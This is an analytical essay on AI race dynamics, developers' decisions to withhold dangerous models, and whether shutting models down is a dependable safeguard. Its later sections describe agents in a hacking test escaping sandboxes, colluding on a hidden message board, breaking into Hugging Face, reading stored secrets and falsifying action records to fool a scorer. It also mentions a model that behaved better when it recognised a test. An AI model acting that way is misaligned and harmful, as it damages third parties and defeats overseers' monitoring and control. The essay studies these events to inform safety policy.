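- Each of n teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.
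- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing to a rival. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

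es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. When µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Each of the five starts with a lower chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own skill, or everybody's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

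| Teams and conditions | Nobody's skill known | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity halved | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, skill twice as important | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, skill twice as important | 60% | 67% | 67% |

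The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because they can tell when cutting corners would help. A team that knows a rival is close behind is under pressure to take risks that a team with a long lead can avoid. More rivals usually make the race more dangerous too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

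The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. It also lets teams trade safety for speed without limit. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the paper, suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all, in which case cutting that safety would slow them down.

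Enmity (e) matters most for LeCun's argument. Someone who says that developers live on the same planet as everyone else is assuming that they would much rather lose to a rival than die, which would make e small. In the simplest case with five teams and µ = 1, they would choose full safety if e were 0.2 or less. But developers find some rivals less acceptable than others. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" in the same passage where he says that Anthropic would stop. The worse a developer thinks a rival's victory would be, the more risk it will take to prevent it.

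All the teams would gain by agreeing to be careful. For two teams that know each other's skill, with µ and e both 1, the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team an average payoff of 1/6 if they race and 1/2 if both choose full safety. But once one team is being careful, the other can gain by cutting corners.

### A race between three companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies racing from AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It separates two reasons the companies might go too fast. Each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

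| What the companies face | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both reasons to hurry | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule on research effort | 69 months | 6% |

If the prize remains but each company takes into account all the danger its own research creates, the chance of catastrophe is 33%. The companies race much faster when both reasons apply than when only one does.

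The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed how fast the companies race, then set the strength of the contest to match that speed. The results are therefore evidence about how the incentives interact, not about how likely a catastrophe is. The common rule also nearly halts research into more capable AI, leaving it only 0.06% of computing power.

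In Gan's model, companies respond to better safety work by going faster, which offsets some of its benefit. When the share of computing power spent on safety rose from 5% to 25%, the companies also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow down only partly.

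### When developers honestly disagree

Somebody might release a dangerous model even without competition. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone but judge a risky action differently. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

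If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The public is protected only if every developer holds back. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten.

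Correlated errors lower these figures. If all the developers relied on the same test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one was wrong would stay at 10% however many there were. If five developers relied on a shared test half the time and on independent judgement the rest of the time, that chance would be about 25%. But when a shared test fails, every developer relying on it is wrong and none can warn the others, whereas five independent developers would all be wrong only once in 100,000 cases.

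*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that developers can also protect themselves by allowing for their own fallibility. A developer that alone wants to release a system should ask what the others have noticed. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, the best policy for two decision-makers is to act only if the apparent benefit exceeds about half the typical error in their estimates, and for four, only if it exceeds the whole of that error. This is good advice, but a developer may not know how many rivals have a similar system or whether they have decided to withhold it, and it may lose the prize by waiting.

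*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the consensus have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this about the historical record. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. Most of these people also could not have ended civilisation by being wrong, so their record is weak evidence about a decision that could.

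### A danger that nobody saw

A developer can be careful, face no rivals and still release a dangerous system because it passed every test. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two such cases among the ways a catastrophic system could come into use. People may not recognise how powerful the system is, or may not recognise that its aims conflict with theirs. The developer does not knowingly take a catastrophic risk in either case, so its wish to survive gives it no reason to stop.

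Tests for dangerous abilities can miss some of them because the tests estimate only a lower bound on what a model can do, as *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) explains. If testers cannot get a model to break into a computer, a more skilful user may still manage it. Tests of behaviour can miss dangerous behaviour if the model acts differently when it identifies a situation as a test.

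If one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models and passes all the safe ones, a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, that chance is 5.8%, and further tests of the same kind cannot bring it below about 5.3%. A developer that ran 20 such tests could sincerely believe that it had nearly eliminated the risk.

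Some models appear to recognise tests. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it said it was being tested. Recognising a test is not in itself a sign of bad intentions, since a model with no harmful aims can notice a test and behave as usual. The findings mainly show that a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, especially for a model capable enough to tell tests from real work. LeCun's jet engines are easier to certify because an engine cannot tell when it is being inspected.

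Developers can make tests more realistic, and they can release a model to a few users first and watch what happens. A gradual release works well if the problem shows up early and on a small scale, but poorly if the model behaves well until it has more access or if the problem appears only when many copies interact.

Competition makes developers more likely to miss dangers because it leaves less time to find them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) doubled the speed of development. Safety researchers would have about half as long to study each generation of models, and the race would also draw people and computing power away from safety research.

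### Few developers, who can talk to each other

Defenders of the argument can reply that only a few developers matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today. With three developers instead of ten, and the same 10% error rate, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 65% to 27%.

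That is a large improvement, but the chance is still far from zero. To bring it below 0.01%, each of the three developers would have to misjudge a dangerous system less than once in 30,000 times. The number of developers also grows, since companies behind the frontier tend to reach the same abilities within months. Unless people have found a defence by then, those companies' caution matters too.

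Another reply is that developers can share what they know. If one company finds that a training method produces deceptive models, it can warn the others, who have strong reason to listen because their own survival is at stake. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend pooling evidence, though they note that people often disagree even after seeing the same facts. Rivals may also hesitate to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research could advance dangerous abilities or expose sensitive information.

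Race models differ on whether openness helps, apparently because they make different assumptions about whether rivals can react to each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose their safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms that can keep reacting to each other, and found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a bigger lead before its rival responds. Real companies can react, so openness should help them keep to an agreement. Without an agreement, learning that a rival is close behind may make them hurry.

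In Gan's model, companies slow down of their own accord if all of them publish their research findings at once, because none of them can then get ahead. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

The most hopeful reply is that the leading companies can agree to be careful, and some have begun to try. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and called for common limits on the pace of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

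Amodei also thinks that competition can spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practice badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading it makes up for encouraging the race.

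Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the companies set their own pace at all. He points out that when Anthropic called for a slowdown, it was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Even a company that sincerely believes in caution can have a great deal to lose by acting on it.

An agreement that needs everyone's consent can also fail easily. If each of five developers is 90% likely to join, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 59%. Competition law may be another obstacle. Amodei wrote that companies would need an exemption from it to coordinate their pace, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown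 pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they based their case on the companies' public statements.

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed. Its audits could make each company's work safer, but in his model they do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

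## What developers have done when a model looked dangerous

At least half a dozen times since 2019, developers have held back a model that worried them. They usually postponed the release or limited it to chosen customers. Outright refusal to release a model is much rarer, and rivals often had a similar model on the market within months.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any opening sentence with a page of fluent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others online, so it published only a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

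The delay lasted almost nine months, but OpenAI was the only source of such a model for about six of them. That summer Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI and others. The public got such a model anyway in August, when two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model, which they said cost about $50,000 to train.

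OpenAI held GPT-2 back in early 2019 because it suspected the model was dangerous, and the model turned out to be much less harmful than OpenAI had feared. This is good evidence that a developer will hold a model back on suspicion alone. But OpenAI had no product to sell at the time and no rival about to take its customers, so it lost very little by waiting.

### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Google had more to lose by waiting, but it still kept LaMDA, a conversational model it announced in May 2021, from the public. It did so partly because chatbots state falsehoods and repeat prejudices, which could embarrass a company that people trust for search results. Anthropic finished a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and also held it back, because it feared starting a race between AI companies.

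OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's management soon declared a "code red". In January 2023 The New York Times described a Google presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would take when releasing AI. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public that March, and Anthropic began selling access to Claude the same month. Bard still made things up, but by then Google had much more to lose by delaying its release.

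OpenAI withheld Voice Engine, which copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording, for longer. It showed the program in March 2024, gave it to a small group of partners, and a year later had still not released it widely. This is closer to refusing to release a model than the other early cases were. But it did little to keep voice cloning from fraudsters, because ElevenLabs had been selling it to the public since 2023.

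### Promises in writing

Anthropic made "we would not release it" a formal policy in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". OpenAI published a draft Preparedness Framework that December. It barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from further developing a model whose risk remained "critical".

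In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold.

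The commitments match LeCun's claim almost exactly, and his employer signed them. But they are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also signed, and in 2026 it published the weights of GLM-5.3 after holding them back for two weeks.

Companies also seldom withhold a model that reaches a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. It strengthened its security, added filters against such requests, and released the model. Anthropic's policy was meant to work this way, and the decision may well have been right. But once the model was on sale, public safety depended on the filters.

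Commercial deadlines can also leave less time for the tests that these decisions depend on. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had about a week to complete the main safety tests on GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

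### What happens if a rival goes first

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to deal with less careful competitors. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and say publicly that it was adjusting them. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

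OpenAI reasons that its own caution achieves little once the danger exists elsewhere. Anthropic had written a similar exception into its policy in October 2024 and promised to press the American government for regulation if it ever used the exception.

The argument that a developer can relax its rules because a rival has already taken the risk works better for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who can already download one model that writes computer viruses gains little from a second. But if each new system has its own 2% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, a second system raises the total risk from 2% to almost 4%.

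Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy with a new version that no longer committed it to pause alone. It separated what it would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards moved into the second group. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- Tests had become too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.
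- Governments had not passed the regulation that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage.
- No company could meet the highest requirements by itself. Protecting weights against the most capable states, for example, would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. It wrote that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy also required regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

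There is a good case for the change, because a promise that a company expects to break is worth little. But the change is also direct evidence against treating a developer's refusal to proceed as a dependable safeguard. The company best known for promising to stop concluded, before any emergency tested the promise, that it would not help to stop alone, and it named competition as a reason.

### Claude Mythos Preview

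Six weeks later Anthropic withheld a model from the public anyway. It announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, after the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In a test on flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

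Anthropic said that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". It gave the model to a group that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The participants would use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. It aimed eventually to release models of the same ability to everyone, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

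Anthropic refused to sell one model to the general public but planned to sell its successors. It noticed the danger before release, restricted the model without waiting for an order, and gave up some income. This case is the best evidence so far that developers will hold back a dangerous system.

Competition shortened the partners' head start. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another large jump in hacking ability, after 16 days, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in less than five months. Anthropic released the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by June, although the government then made it withdraw them for a few weeks. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of roughly two weeks to five months, depending on how closely a rival model must match it to end that head start.

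Mythos Preview was risky mainly because of what criminals or hostile states might do with it, so Anthropic could reduce the risk by choosing its customers. Limiting access would have helped much less if the model had done harm on its own initiative, because Anthropic's staff and dozens of other organisations were still running it.

### The delay of November 2026

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei described what Anthropic had recently done to slow down. Two of these decisions concerned different models at different stages, though some press reports treated them as one.

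- Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and the security of its weights.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask for and what the model answers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the existing ones were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required.

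The release pause fits LeCun's claim better than the training delay, because the pause lasts until Anthropic meets a condition. The training delay has no fixed end either, since Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that neither decision affects the models already on sale.

Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could halve its lead.

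The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used, estimated that Anthropic's 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figure is small largely because Anthropic has postponed one training run without stopping its research, so researchers can keep improving their methods and use them when the run begins.

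This estimate measures only how much later dangerous abilities arrive, but the six weeks could also make the next model safer. Rojas reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. If they solve a serious problem, the delay will have been worth far more than three days. But six weeks may be too short. In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of that.

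ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, a year at that speed would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before (2 × 46/52).

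In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50. He changed the 50 to 85 after reading in November that Anthropic would wait just 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

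Other readers wondered whether Anthropic had slowed down at all. One, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the time and computing power on the later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public pretence. Anthropic's outside evaluators, which Johnson reports now include METR and two other organisations, could also check.

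Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company first sold shares to the public and raised $81 billion. One day's trading is weak evidence, because other news also moves share prices and the delay was only six weeks. But it does not support the fear that shareholders will force a company to abandon even modest restraint.

### Why a worried developer carries on

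Amodei does not think the risk is near zero. He wrote in November that developers could never reduce it "to precisely zero" but could make it "very small" with the right choices. According to RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15% to 25%. Yet Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

RogerDearnaley argues that these positions are consistent. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads the race and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance to 60%.

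The answer changes if stopping might persuade everyone else to slow down. Let q be the chance that it does, and suppose that a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping is then better if

0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

which requires q to be above about 57%. A company that doubts its influence will therefore keep going, even though it believes that everyone would be safer if all of them slowed down.

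The argument is reasonable on its own assumptions, but any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can use it. Several companies could each continue for this reason, though they cannot all be the safest. LeCun expected developers not to build a system they knew was unsafe, but a developer that accepts these numbers builds one despite a one-in-five chance of disaster, because it thinks leaving the work to rivals would be more dangerous.

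Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he doubts careful American companies can reduce the risk that far without an international agreement.

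### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather "never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They think every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

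The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

A shared limit needs a shared measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the idea a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

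perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. (In practice, models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.) If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

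Anyone with access to a model's predictions can calculate its perplexity on the same text, but perplexity is a less direct measure of danger. Developers train a model further after pretraining, for example by rewarding it for completing tasks, and this can make it a much better agent without making it any better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do with a computer.

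Amodei would also make further training or release conditional on safety. Johnson reports that Amodei considered slowing AI down either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking new models until their safeguards catch up. He preferred blocking models because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland prefers limiting computing power. He argues that nobody yet knows how to assess these risks well, so any decision to block a particular model will involve a disputed judgement.

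These proposals have support inside the companies. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's head of safety signed a letter from AI company staff asking for the ability to control the pace of development. People who build frontier models evidently worry about them, as defenders of the argument would expect, but the signatories were asking for a means of slowing down that they did not yet have.

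OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, and says that its pause in training earlier in 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company broke the limit. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to lower its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without proper safeguards.

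## Use inside the company before release

A company that decides not to release a model still has it, and its staff may be using it every day. Developers spend months training and testing a frontier model before any customer sees it, and often use it for their own coding and research during that time. Withholding the model prevents customers from misusing it, but does not prevent the model from causing harm while running on the developer's own computers.

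An internal model often has fewer restrictions than a released one. Staff connect it to private code and company networks because that makes it more useful to them. Testers also turn off some of the safeguards used in the released version, such as filters that block requests for help with hacking, so that they measure the model rather than the filters.

### Two routes to catastrophe

In April 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described two ways internal use could end in catastrophe.

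In one scenario, a company uses a model to help build later models, but the model's aims differ from those the company intended. The model might write training code, choose training data or grade its successors, and so pass its aims on to them or weaken the tests that would reveal the problem. If people checked a smaller share of the work with each generation, they could lose control even if the company never released a model.

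The other route does not require a faulty model. A company whose models did most of its research could pull far ahead of its rivals and of governments without telling anyone. A few people could then gain economic or political power that nobody else could check. An off switch would be little help because those same people would control it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined what AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could do. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made one very hard to stop, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. Any company could have withdrawn from the exercise without the public learning of it, so METR may have missed companies with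 worse results.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string, or flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct internet access, and was not supposed to communicate with the others. But the agents could fetch software packages from a service on OpenAI's network.

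OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the main model as a research prototype, similar in scale to the released model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it, so a decision not to release it could not have prevented the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5% of the agents involved.

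Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them reached the internet through unknown flaws in the package service. They also found they could leave messages for one another there. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had used the main message board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

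Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found them. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check this. They spent the next few days trying to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and test data, mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

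On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next day, at 16:07 UTC, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. About 700 agents took part. Many stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not discover, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

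Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One described it in its reasoning as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to join. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% joined in. The agents' doubts were therefore a weak safeguard, because an agent could set them aside and defer to others.

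### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three earlier warnings.

- Agents in a training run had set up an earlier message board on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using it, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
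- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Staff found that somebody had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

The people leading the response in July did not know how important the message board was. They repaired the flaw they had found, and agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake by fixing one fault without asking what else it revealed.

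The warning of 27 June is the hardest to reconcile with relying on an off switch. The monitoring worked, and staff identified the right test and had the power to stop it, but they decided they didn't need to. At that point the agents had not attacked Hugging Face, and stopping a large test over some odd network traffic may have seemed excessive.

OpenAI had four warnings, counting the one that finally succeeded. If each had independently had a 95% chance of leading OpenAI to stop the tests for good, it would have missed at least three of them only about once in 2,000 times. The warnings were probably not independent, because staff misunderstood the same behaviour each time. That makes the missed warnings less surprising, but it also means that more warnings of the same kind might have helped little.

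### Finding the attackers and stopping them

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents, and the next day it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July started the investigation, nearly eight days after the first command on a Hugging Face server. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. Some of them ran on a second internal-only model, which had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the package service. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they used these to disable the tool, but the credentials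 could have been very useful to a system trying to avoid detection.

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same credentials. OpenAI told the public about the incident the next day.

Shutting down the whole family of models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported stopping all work involving the family and locking away its weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been handling a small amount of work. OpenAI owned the models and badly wanted to stop them, but it needed more than a week to find every version in use.

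### Did the off switch work?

A defender of the off switch can point out that the tests stopped once OpenAI ordered them to. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI reports no agent copying its own weights elsewhere or resisting shutdown. They were trying to pass a test. METR found that some even volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results, and several crashed or ended their own runs. Agents with a strong drive to survive would have refused. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent decided to wait for the service to recover and another told the board that its credentials no longer worked.

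OpenAI had also lowered its safeguards for the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in a later experiment, ChatGPT's standing instructions and controls made a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a released model would attack somebody.

A hundredfold reduction may still leave some agents misbehaving when a company runs tens of thousands of them. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board would have been 4% of them. A hundredfold cut would leave 12, and one agent was enough to start the main board. Developers also normally lower safeguards in tests of this kind, so the same conditions will recur unless they find other ways to contain the models.

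The delay in noticing is harder to dismiss. These agents were not trying to hide from people, yet they attacked another company for two days and OpenAI found out more than a week later. A model that wanted to avoid being shut down would have had the same time to copy itself or tamper with the controls.

Some of the agents were learning skills that would help with this. They believed the scorer would read the record of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify it. METR found that agents had replaced a command's real output with false output in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. All the cases it found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the records its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI had supplied the records METR was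 reading.

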